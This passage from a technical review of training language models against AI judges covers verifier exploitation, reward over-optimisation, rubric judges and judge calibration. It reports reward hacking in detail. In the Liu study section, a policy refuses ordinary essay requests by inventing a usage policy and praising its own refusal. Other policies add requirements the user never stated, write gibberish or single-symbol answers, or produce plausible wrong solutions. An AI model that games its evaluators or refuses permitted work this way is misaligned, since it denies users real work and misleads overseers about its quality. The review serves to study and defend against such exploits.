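Exposure measures only the start of training, so it can't predict what follows the first exploit. In the run with two patterns, the empty explanation began to spread at step 70 and had replaced the claim of authority by step 300. Once most answers in a group claim authority and the judge usually accepts them, only a pattern it accepts even more often earns an above-average reward.

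The study shows which weakness a policy exploits when it can readily exploit several, but not how it comes to write these patterns in the first place. The original policy wrote them only 19 times in 174,760 responses, and without the added examples it exploited nothing within 300 steps. All the runs used one small policy and maths problems with whole-number answers.

### Why hard problems make it worse

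Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. The training algorithm, GRPO, helps explain this, because it compares each answer with the others in its group. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, an accepted answer receives an advantage of

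√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

which sets how strongly the update favors it. On hard problems the judges that policies could exploit accepted about 20% of early answers, which gives an advantage of 1.9. On easy problems they accepted about 64%, which gives 0.7. A worthless answer that passes is therefore worth more than twice as much where correct answers are rare.

Rejected answers also affect training, so a pattern becomes more common on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. A claim of authority that passes 61% of the time easily meets that condition on hard problems, but not on easy ones. The hard and easy problems came from partly different sources, but the gap in the judges' early acceptance rates was about as large when Lyu and colleagues compared problems from a single source.

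### Answers that work on every problem

A verifier might accept an ordinary wrong answer, such as a particular number, on one problem but will reject it on most others. But a policy can give a single symbol as its answer to every problem. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, isolated this difference in a network small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. The network learned 64 multiplication problems. The verifier accepted exactly one designated wrong answer to each, which kept its error rate constant while the researchers varied only how many problems shared a wrong answer.

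At the start, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. Training reduced this to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, the average ended at 16%, with individual runs between 2% and 56%. That average is too uncertain to count as a rise, but with a larger step size the share of wrong answers rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

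This happens because the network uses the same parameters for every problem. Rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on the others too, and each problem where it is rejected makes it less likely again. If it is accepted on most problems, little offsets the increase. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, it no longer mattered whether the problems shared the same wrong answer.

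This is a very small model of training, but its condition for a wrong answer to spread resembles the one Lyu and colleagues found with real judges. In both, a wrong answer spreads when the verifier accepts it at a higher rate across problems than it accepts the policy's answers overall. This condition also affects which errors a developer should fix first. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors, and the resulting policies differed by up to 38 percentage points in true accuracy. Removing errors on wrong answers that the model repeated across problems helped most.

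## Training a policy against judges that reason and judges that do not

Essay writing and other open-ended tasks have no reference answer, so researchers who study training on them often use two judges. One supplies the rewards, and a stronger one, called the gold judge, only tracks the policy's progress.

### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this design with scalar heads in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). During training, the training judge's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the same thing happens without training when a user picks the best of many answers by the judge's score. Researchers usually plot both scores against the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values. *Inverse Reinforcement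 Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) measures over-optimisation by the distance between the two curves.

Learned rewards still fail in this way. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy apologised persistently, and training collapsed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trains policies against Bradley-Terry judges to counsel patients and write stories. It treats a rising reward combined with a falling benchmark score as the sign of hacking.

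### Reasoning judges under a reasoning gold judge

In their 2026 experiments, Liu and colleagues tested whether reasoning changes this curve. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It rated answers from 0 to 9, and they trained Qwen3 models as judges to predict those ratings. Judges without reasoning (1.7 to 14 billion parameters) learned to output only the rating. Reasoning judges (1.7 to 8 billion) first learned to imitate the gold judge's rationales, then were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate ratings. Liu and colleagues used these judges to train three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps.

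The policies exploited every judge that didn't reason. Most policies eventually earned the top score of 9 from the judge they were trained against, while their gold scores collapsed. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and collapsed later, but they still collapsed with the 14-billion-parameter judge. A KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point, but none of the four penalty strengths tried with that judge and the Llama policy helped.

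Gold scores kept rising for policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies trained against the smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, reached a higher peak than those trained against non-reasoning judges, but their scores then declined too.

### What the best policy wrote

The sudden improvement came from a deceptive strategy, which Liu and colleagues found throughout the more than 100 answers they read by the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy refused ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on personal habits, and invented a usage policy that forbade exactly that request. It also added a passage, set off as if it were not part of the answer, that praised the refusal as correct. In one published judgment, the gold judge treated the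 invented usage policy as real, concluded that a refusal was appropriate, and gave the answer a 9.

The judging prompt already warned against answers written to obtain a high score. The researchers changed the prompt several times to target this pattern, but the gold judge still missed it.

The trick also worked on a different judge. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public test that by default uses GPT-4.1 to compare a model's answers with a baseline model's. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and close to OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but 39.1% on hard technical prompts. The other two policies didn't do as well on this test.

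The rising gold scores are therefore not evidence of better writing. The gold judge also writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and the smaller judges had learned from that reasoning, so text that misleads the smaller judges is likely to mislead the gold judge too. The result is more worrying than ordinary over-optimisation because the gold score never fell, which is the usual warning sign. The slower rise in the first several hundred steps may still include real improvement, since the published example comes from step 1,100.

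Liu and colleagues did not test scalar heads. They read both kinds of judge through the expected score, so their comparison isolates the effect of reasoning and the training that goes with it, not the effect of the readout.

### Imitating the gold judge's reasoning

Several further experiments help show what made the reasoning judges different. The table gives agreement with the gold judge as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, multiplied by 100.

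| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policy's gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning learned from rating rewards only | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| 8B, imitated short rationales (43 tokens) | 79.9 | Mostly declined |
| 8B, imitated medium rationales (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but short of the best |
| 4B, imitated long rationales | 85.9 | Kept rising |
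| 8B, imitated long rationales (982 tokens) | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement on fixed answers doesn't explain the outcomes. Three of these judges have an agreement of about 86, but the policies trained against them had three different outcomes. With rubrics, which were lists of standards that the gold judge wrote for each request, the 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the best reasoning judge did, but the policies still exploited it.

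Reasoning alone doesn't explain the outcomes. Judges that learned to reason only from rewards for accurate ratings, without seeing the gold judge's rationales, failed in the same way as judges that didn't reason. When an untrained Qwen3-4B served as the reasoning judge, the policies' scores from the gold judge improved little.

The successful judges had all learned to imitate the gold judge's long rationales. This may have taught them to check answers more carefully, so that only an elaborate trick still worked. They may also have picked up the gold judge's blind spots. Both explanations fit the results, and distinguishing them would require human ratings of the answers. The comparison of short and long rationales is ambiguous in the same way, because the gold judge used long rationales when it scored the policies.

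Pairwise judges showed the same pattern. An answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. On fixed pairs, the reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge 94.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the judge without reasoning. The policy trained with the reasoning judge scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing and 86.2% on its hard prompts, second only to o3 on both. Its answers included requirements the user had never stated, text that met those requirements, and repeated self-praise. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the added requirements as the user's own, much as in the invented example of the yearly saving in the cable problem. Pairwise training took about six times as long because the judge has to compare the answers in each group with one another.

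### A gold judge that does not reason

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found nearly the opposite. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that picks the better of two short stories without reasoning. It was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with them on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its verdicts, some to answer directly and others to reason first.

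For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories and the judge compared them in both orders. If the two verdicts cancelled out, the trainer discarded the pair. Otherwise, a DPO update made the preferred story more likely and the other less likely. The policy then wrote new pairs, so the judge always compared stories from the latest version of the policy.

The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on fixed pairs more often than the judges without reasoning at every size, but they did worse as a source of rewards in seven of eight settings. The table gives the difference, in Elo points, between the best gold ratings that the two policies reached. A positive number favours the judge without reasoning.

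| Policy | Judge | Difference in peak rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The average difference is 126 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about two comparisons in three. The policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more of their gains by the end, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained with judges that do not reason. The intervals cover only the uncertainty in the recorded comparisons, not the variation between training runs.

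More training could also make a reasoning judge a worse source of rewards. A 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of fixed pairs after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but training with the 250-step version produced a better policy.

These findings conflict less with those of Liu and colleagues than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge writes no rationales, so their reasoning judges had none to imitate and learned from rewards for correct verdicts. Reasoning judges trained that way also did badly in Liu and colleagues' study. In both studies, the policy with the highest gold score was trained against the kind of judge that most resembled the gold judge. For Liu and colleagues, whose gold judge reasons, that was a judge trained to imitate long rationales, and for Raychev and colleagues it was a judge that answers directly. Raychev and colleagues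 suggest shared preferences as a possible explanation but haven't tested it. Their judges also differ in training method, since the direct ones learned from labelled examples and the reasoning ones through reinforcement learning.

The one check with another judge was inconclusive. Qwen3-235B compared the best stories from two of the settings and preferred those from policies trained against the judge without reasoning in 42 of 80 cases. High gold ratings also coincided with repetitive writing. In the setting with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a judge of the same size, 94% of the stories that the direct judge had rewarded shared the same opening line. A judge that sees two stories at a time cannot detect such repetition across the whole set.

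Judge size had a more consistent effect. With the 4-billion-parameter policy, the largest direct judge (14 billion) gave the best result, so using a judge larger than the policy it trains can help. Among reasoning judges, the one with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 14 billion.

### Wrong answers that become more convincing

Maths problems with known answers remove the need for a gold judge, as long as the training judge isn't shown them. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used grade-school problems, with Qwen3-4B both writing and judging the answers. In each round, the model wrote four answers to every question and marked each one right or wrong. DPO then made the accepted answers more likely. The required answer format left little room for working, which kept accuracy low.

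After two rounds, the judge's acceptance rate had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, using the same algorithm and data, the acceptance rate stayed flat and accuracy rose by 0.03. The judge's rewards therefore caused the rise in acceptance. The newly accepted wrong answers were shorter than the earlier ones and neatly laid out, but they contained arithmetic mistakes. This policy learned to write plausible solutions, unlike the policies that learned to write single symbols for a verifier.

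Other judges that had played no part in the training also accepted more of the policy's wrong answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B, solving the problem itself | 1.2% | 1.0% |

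The judge's share of accepted answers depends on the policy's accuracy and on two properties of the judge:

share accepted = accuracy × share of right answers accepted + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

The share of answers a judge accepts can exceed the policy's accuracy by at most 1 − accuracy, which happens when the judge accepts everything. A policy that is right 20% of the time can therefore inflate its score by up to 80 points, and this one inflated it by 74. When the model could reason before answering, it was right 84% of the time, so it could inflate its score by at most 16 points, and the measured inflation was 9. Verifiers are easier to exploit on hard problems for a related reason.

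The remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to have the judge solve the problem without seeing the policy's answer and accept that answer only if it matches the judge's own. The judge can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't be higher than its error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. When used as the reward, this method accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

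The judge can also see the policy's answer, as long as it commits to its own first. On a smaller sample, a prompt that told the judge to recompute the result and reject if uncertain left the false-positive rate at 71.9%. Requiring the judge to write "My answer" and a result before any comparison lowered the rate to 1.2%. Zhou attributes the difference to anchoring, in which a judge that starts from the policy's answer tends to end up agreeing with it. The acceptance rule may also have contributed, since checking whether two numbers match leaves the judge less discretion than giving a general verdict.

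The setting suits this remedy unusually well, because Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of the problems as a judge but only about 20% in the format it had to use as a policy. For programming problems, Zhou instead let a judge pick the best of 16 programs and compared its approval with hidden test results. Committing to its own solution first reduced the excess approval from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were usually wrong. Essays have no single answer that a judge could commit to.

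The inflation isn't certain to occur either. When Zhou repeated the self-play with Gemma-3-12B, it appeared in three of five runs.

### Does the judge set the pace, or its lead over the policy?

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested whether a judge is safer from exploitation when it is much more capable than the policy, or whether only the judge's own ability matters. The token-probability judges saw a maths problem and a solution and answered Yes or No without reasoning. The table shows the results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters that solved 33% of held-out problems before training.

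| Judge | AUROC at start | Answers accepted, start to step 150 | Answers correct at step 150 | Excess acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 68% to 100% | 9% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 57% to 91% | 25% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 47% to 58% | 33% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 60% to 91% | 11% | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 60% to 88% | 30% | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 62% to 100% | 2% | 0.99 |
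| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 59% to 94% | 21% | 0.85 |

Excess acceptance is the rise in the false-positive rate as a share of the largest rise possible:

(rate late in training − rate at start) / (1 − rate at start)

Qwen2.5-7B, the best judge in the table, accepted 16% of wrong answers at the start of training and 47% by the end, which is 0.37 of the way to accepting all of them. In one wrong answer that it accepted, with a score of 0.82, a larger policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41.

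Wang compared pairings for which the two explanations predict different results. The gap in ability is wider between the 0.5B policy and the 3B judge than between a 1.5B policy and the 7B judge. If a wider gap protected the judge, excess acceptance should have taken at least as long to reach one half with the 3B judge. It reached one half at about step 26 with the 3B judge and step 90 with the 7B judge. A second comparison supported the same conclusion.

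Across the 12 combinations of policy and judge, excess acceptance was lower for judges with a higher starting AUROC (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The data are too few to rule out an effect of the gap. Model family also mattered, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended between 0.37 and 0.85.

Judge rewards produced no clear gain in accuracy in any combination. With rewards for correct answers, the 1.5B policy gained 5 points, while the 0.5B policy gained only 2, which could be chance. The smaller policy might not have improved much under any reward in so short a run, so the judge may not be the reason it failed to improve under judge rewards.

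Nearly all of these judges were larger than the policies. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) instead trains a policy in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash against a weaker judge, Flash Lite. The policy quickly learned to exploit the judge, and did so even sooner when the researchers weakened the judge further. The judge stayed reliable throughout training when they added a critic that argues against the policy's answer, which changes what the judge reads but not how it gives its verdict.

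### Scalar heads and other readouts with the same policy

Unlike the training runs discussed so far, those in *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compare a scalar head with another kind of judge. The models being trained generate images. An 8-billion-parameter judge gave its reward either through a scalar regression head or as the probability of "yes". People then scored how well the images matched their prompts.

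| Judge | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No training with a judge | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| Scalar head, one image | 70.8 | 80.7 |
| Probability of yes, one image | 71.6 | 81.0 |
| Probability of yes, with a reference image | 73.0 | 81.6 |

Switching from the scalar head to the probability of yes added 0.8 and 0.3 points. A small difference would be expected, since the two readouts use nearly identical arithmetic and Wu and colleagues trained the one-image version mainly with the Bradley-Terry loss too. Other changes helped more. Training the judge on written explanations raised the Seedream score from 81.6 to 83.6, although the judge gave its yes or no before any explanation when it supplied rewards. As the judge's size increased from 1 to 26 billion parameters, the score rose from 74.9 to 84.8.

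Wu and colleagues also conclude that the yes-probability judge resists reward hacking better, because its rewards varied more during training. They take low variance as a sign that the policy produces uniform images that all score highly, but rewards would also become uniform if the policy learned to do well on every prompt. A regression score and a probability also have different scales, so their variances are not directly comparable. Both readouts improved the images according to the human scores, so the study offers no direct evidence that the policy exploited either one.

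For text, *Writing-Zero* (2025) trained the same base models against a scalar head and against a pairwise written judge. The scalar head was more accurate on some benchmarks for judges, but a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy trained with it began to write gibberish, which still earned an unusually high score on WritingBench, a public writing test. A second pair of policies started from a model already trained in writing. When the two were compared directly, the one trained with the written judge won 28 times, tied 120 times and lost 18 times, a difference that could easily be chance. The two kinds of judge also came with different training algorithms, so the collapse may not be due to the scalar head alone.

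The judge's format made almost no difference in one run on a narrower task. *SHE* (2025) trained a model to decide whether products match a shopper's search. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 77.31 with a scalar head, 77.66 with a generative judge, and 77.04 with neither.

### Judges with rubrics

A rubric replaces one overall verdict with a list of criteria for each question. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The rubrics in Liu and colleagues' experiments didn't protect their judge, though developers hope that narrow criteria leave less room for bias.

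Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a rubric judge known weaknesses on purpose:

reward = judge's score + 0.5 if the answer contains the chosen feature

The researchers trained a Qwen3-4B policy with a bonus tied to one of four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a fixed layout. They trained with each feature on two sets of tasks, instruction following and health questions. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478.

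The timing depended on whether the feature correlated with good answers early in training. The two latest starts, at steps 460 and 478, came in runs where answers with the feature were clearly less likely to succeed at the task. Where the feature was about as common in good answers as in bad ones, the policy usually found it within about 120 steps. Ordinary training on the task probably suppresses a feature that accompanies failure, so the policy rarely writes it and rarely earns the bonus. Exposure plays a similar role with verifiers.

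The bonus for self-praise hurt performance the most. On the health questions, the policy trained with it scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 after training without a bonus and 42.8 before any training. Wang and colleagues add the weakness themselves, so their experiments show how a policy finds a weakness but not which kinds of judge have one.

Rubric judges also have weaknesses that nobody planted. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They used three leading models from different companies as a reference panel. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and counted how many all three panel models rejected.

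With GPT-4o-mini, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving. GPT-OSS-120B reasons before it answers and GPT-4o-mini doesn't, but GPT-OSS-120B is also the better judge in general, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar measure, the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and a stronger judge rejects, and notes that the stronger judge isn't ground truth either.

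Both training judges made the same kinds of mistake in about the same proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many as GPT-OSS-120B. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had left unsaid, and in 29% it accepted a related point or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only two to four times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, so auditing the judges beforehand would have understated the difference.

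A better judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Even when GPT-OSS-120B supplied the rewards, strong judges that used the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, while strong judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics are the cause, because most of their criteria reward an answer for mentioning something and few penalise it for errors.

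## Whether written judgments are better calibrated

If a judge's confidence showed which of its verdicts were likely to be wrong, a developer could send those verdicts to a stronger judge or give them less weight in training. This requires the judge to be calibrated, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right.

### Two measures of calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, with larger bins counting for more:

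ECE = Σ (verdicts in bin / all verdicts) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the probability p that the judge gave to the better answer and 1:

Brier score = average of (1 − p)²

Lower is better for both. Suppose three judges each pick the better answer in seven of ten pairs.

| Judge | Confidence in its verdicts | ECE | Brier score |
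|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 on all ten | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.7 on all ten | 0 | 0.21 |
| Third | 1.0 on four (all right), 0.5 on six (three right) | 0 | 0.15 |

The second and third judges are both perfectly calibrated, but only the third's confidence separates the safe verdicts from those no better than chance. The second's confidence doesn't help anyone find the three errors. Only the Brier score differs between the two judges.

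ECE also depends on how hard the test is. A judge that is always 100% confident has an ECE equal to its error rate, so its ECE is 0.05 on a test it gets 95% right and 0.35 on one it gets 65% right.

### What each format offers as confidence

A scalar head trained on pairs gives only the probability that one answer is preferred to another, based on the gap between their scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that finding the probability that a single answer is correct requires a further step to convert scores into probabilities. The pairwise probability is better founded because training fits the scores by maximum likelihood, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sets out, and the training loss is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match how often people preferred each answer.

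On other data, the scale of the scores can be wrong even if the ranking is right. Doubling every score changes no verdict, but it raises a gap of 0.8 to 1.6 and the matching preference probability from 0.69 to 0.83. *RewardUQ* (2026) applies ECE to these probabilities. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that reward models with higher benchmark accuracy tend to be better calibrated, though not always.

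A token-probability judge gives its confidence directly, but a written verdict comes with none. To get one, the user can ask the judge to state its confidence in words or numbers, or sample several verdicts on the same pair and count how many agree.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. Studies disagree about which signal is better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study that favours stated confidence, one that favours token probabilities on less common questions, and one that favours agreement among samples over stated confidence. It also shows that the choice of measurement can change which signal looks better, even when the answers are the same.

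### The probabilities in the CALM comparison

Lukassen and colleagues measured calibration for their eight typed decision models, which return probabilities without writing anything. They didn't measure it for the written judges, so their study can't show which kind is better calibrated. The table gives results on 439 preference pairs and on 533 pairs about questions with a definite answer, all without added cues.

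| Typed model | Preference: accuracy | Preference: confidence | Preference: ECE | Definite answer: accuracy | Definite answer: confidence | Definite answer: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 75% | 78% | 0.07 | 99% | 91% | 0.08 |
| Perplexity Decider | 75% | 82% | 0.07 | 99% | 94% | 0.05 |
| Jev | 78% | 83% | 0.08 | 100% | 97% | 0.03 |
| Tev1 | 66% | 74% | 0.09 | 99% | 89% | 0.10 |
| Kev | 65% | 71% | 0.10 | 99% | 79% | 0.20 |
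| Clef | 75% | 93% | 0.18 | 99% | 97% | 0.02 |
| Clef Flash | 65% | 86% | 0.21 | 92% | 90% | 0.07 |
| Solar Decide | 67% | 90% | 0.25 | 96% | 95% | 0.03 |

On average, all eight models were overconfident on the preference pairs and underconfident on the others. Lowering a model's confidence on every pair would therefore improve its calibration on the preference pairs but worsen it on the others. Some of the overconfidence may come from the labels, because the rejected answer in a preference dataset is sometimes as good as the chosen one.

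Apart from emotional tone and fake citations on the better answer, the cues mainly flipped verdicts that the typed models had been unsure of, so a low probability was still a useful warning. Lukassen and colleagues cite a similar result for Jev from another study. Swapping the order of the answers flipped 46% of the verdicts with a probability below 0.6, but only 3 of the 1,293 at 0.9 or above.

Splitting the judgment into six criteria and averaging the results lowered the models' average confidence slightly, from 0.87 to 0.84. At the same level of confidence, their verdicts were less likely to flip, but there were more close calls, and the overall share of flips stayed about the same.

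Better-calibrated models were not consistently less biased. The rank correlations between the models' calibration measures and their average bias ranged from −0.36 to 0.40 and changed sign between the two sets of pairs. With only eight models, this can't rule out a modest relationship, but there is no strong reason to expect one, because opposite errors can cancel out when calibration is averaged over verdicts. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts with a confidence of 0.7. In 50 it picks the longer answer and is right 30 times, and in the other 50 it picks the shorter answer and is right 40 times. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so its ECE is zero, even though it is overconfident when it picks the longer answer and underconfident when it picks the shorter one.

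### When the probability is the reward

Several cues often moved the typed models' probabilities by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict. These shifts are too large to be due to chance, because repeating the same prompt moved the median model's probability by only 0.003.

The direction of a shift determines what a policy would learn from it. An emotional tone lowered an answer's probability by 0.27 for the median model. A fake citation lowered it by 0.12 when added to the worse answer and by 0.17 when added to the better one. A claim that the majority favoured an answer raised that answer's probability by 0.10, and by 0.26 for Clef.

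Suppose a judge gives a policy's answer a 0.90 probability of beating a reference answer, and adding a citation would lower this to 0.75. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the citation doesn't change the reward, because the answer still wins. If the reward is the probability, the citation lowers the reward by 0.15, and training will gradually remove citations even though they don't change the verdict.

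### A probability read after reasoning

Reading the probability of the verdict word after the judge has reasoned may seem to combine the advantages of both formats. But that probability depends on the particular reasoning that precedes it. The judge's overall probability of choosing answer A is an average over all the lines of reasoning it might have written:

p(A) = Σ p(reasoning) × p(A | reasoning)

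Suppose 65% of these lines of reasoning clearly conclude in favour of A and 35% clearly conclude in favour of B. The judge's overall probability for A is 0.65, but a user who samples one line of reasoning and reads the probability of A at the verdict word will see a value near 1 or near 0.

*Cherry-pick Override* reports an extreme case of this. Its judges check claims against evidence and can answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient. In 279 responses from gpt-oss-120b, which wrote its reasoning before its verdict, the median probability of the verdict word was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. For 57 claims that the dataset labels "conflicting", the judge chose "supports" or "refutes", and "conflicting" was never among the 20 most likely tokens.

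The missing probability doesn't prove that a judge failed to detect the conflict. Haoran Xu, the paper's author, asked other judges in a fresh prompt whether the same evidence pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra reported the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had wrongly chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. Where they had rightly chosen a side, they reported a conflict only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. Both could therefore detect most of the conflicts they had left out of their verdicts, at least when asked directly. The same test did not work reliably on gpt-oss-120b, so it can't show what that judge had detected.

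The narrowing also appears in ordinary judging. In their study of the judgment distribution, Wang and colleagues found it in every setting where they measured the spread for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, including GPT-4o's ratings of single answers. When GPT-4o chose between two RewardBench answers, for example, the standard deviation fell from 0.065 without reasoning to 0.002 with it.

Losing this spread can reduce accuracy. When judges rated single answers on RewardBench, removing the reasoning raised the accuracy of the expected score by 6.5 points on average over four judges. It raised the accuracy of the most likely score by only 1.4 points, which suggests that much of the gain came from restoring the spread. But when the judges chose between two answers, reasoning usually helped. Prometheus-2-7B picked the better MT-Bench answer 75.4% of the time with reasoning and 33.4% without it. Wang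 and colleagues suggest that small models need the reasoning to compare two answers at all, and that this benefit outweighs the lost spread.

They also measured squared error, which equals the Brier score when each pair has a single right answer. When the judges gave no reasoning, using the expected score instead of the most likely one lowered this error on RewardBench from 0.118 to 0.102 for GPT-4o and from 0.192 to 0.155 for Llama. Except for one older fine-tuned judge, the judges were general models that wrote a brief explanation when prompted, so the accuracy results may not hold for judges trained to reason at length.

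### Stated confidence and repeated verdicts

Sampling several lines of reasoning and counting the verdicts gives a rough estimate of the sum in the formula above. With a true probability of 0.65 and ten samples, the standard error is about 0.15. Ten samples also take ten times as much compute as a single verdict, while asking the judge to state its confidence adds almost none.

In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) compared the two on judges that reason before their verdict. They tested three general models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and a version of each fine-tuned for judging. They also trained a probe, a small linear model that predicts whether the verdict is right from the judge's hidden state at the last token. The table shows their reported expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over the six judges.

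| Test | Stated confidence | Agreement among 10 verdicts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correctness | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| PPE, human preference | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| JudgeBench | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| RewardBench | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Agreement was less well calibrated than stated confidence on average, but this varied between models. On the human preference pairs, the untuned Qwen judge had an ECE of 0.08 with agreement and 0.19 with stated confidence, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge had 0.23 with agreement and 0.12 with stated confidence. Agreement can be high even when a judge is wrong, because it can repeat the same mistake ten times.

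*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that the stated confidence of models trained with reinforcement learning is unreliable, usually more so than their token probabilities. Among Radharapu and colleagues' judges, fine-tuning had no consistent effect on the calibration of stated confidence. On the correctness pairs, it raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge from 0.17 to 0.21 but lowered the 70-billion-parameter judge's from 0.13 to 0.07.

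The judges are overconfident everywhere. Their stated confidence has low error on RewardBench probably because the test is easier, so their high confidence happens to match how often they are right, and not because their judgment is better there.

These results don't support the idea that written judgments are better calibrated. On human preference pairs, the ECE of stated confidence ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the six judges, within the range of 0.07 to 0.25 for the typed models. The two studies used different pairs and models, so the comparison is only rough. A proper test would use the same model and pairs to compare the probability of a bare verdict with a confidence stated after reasoning.

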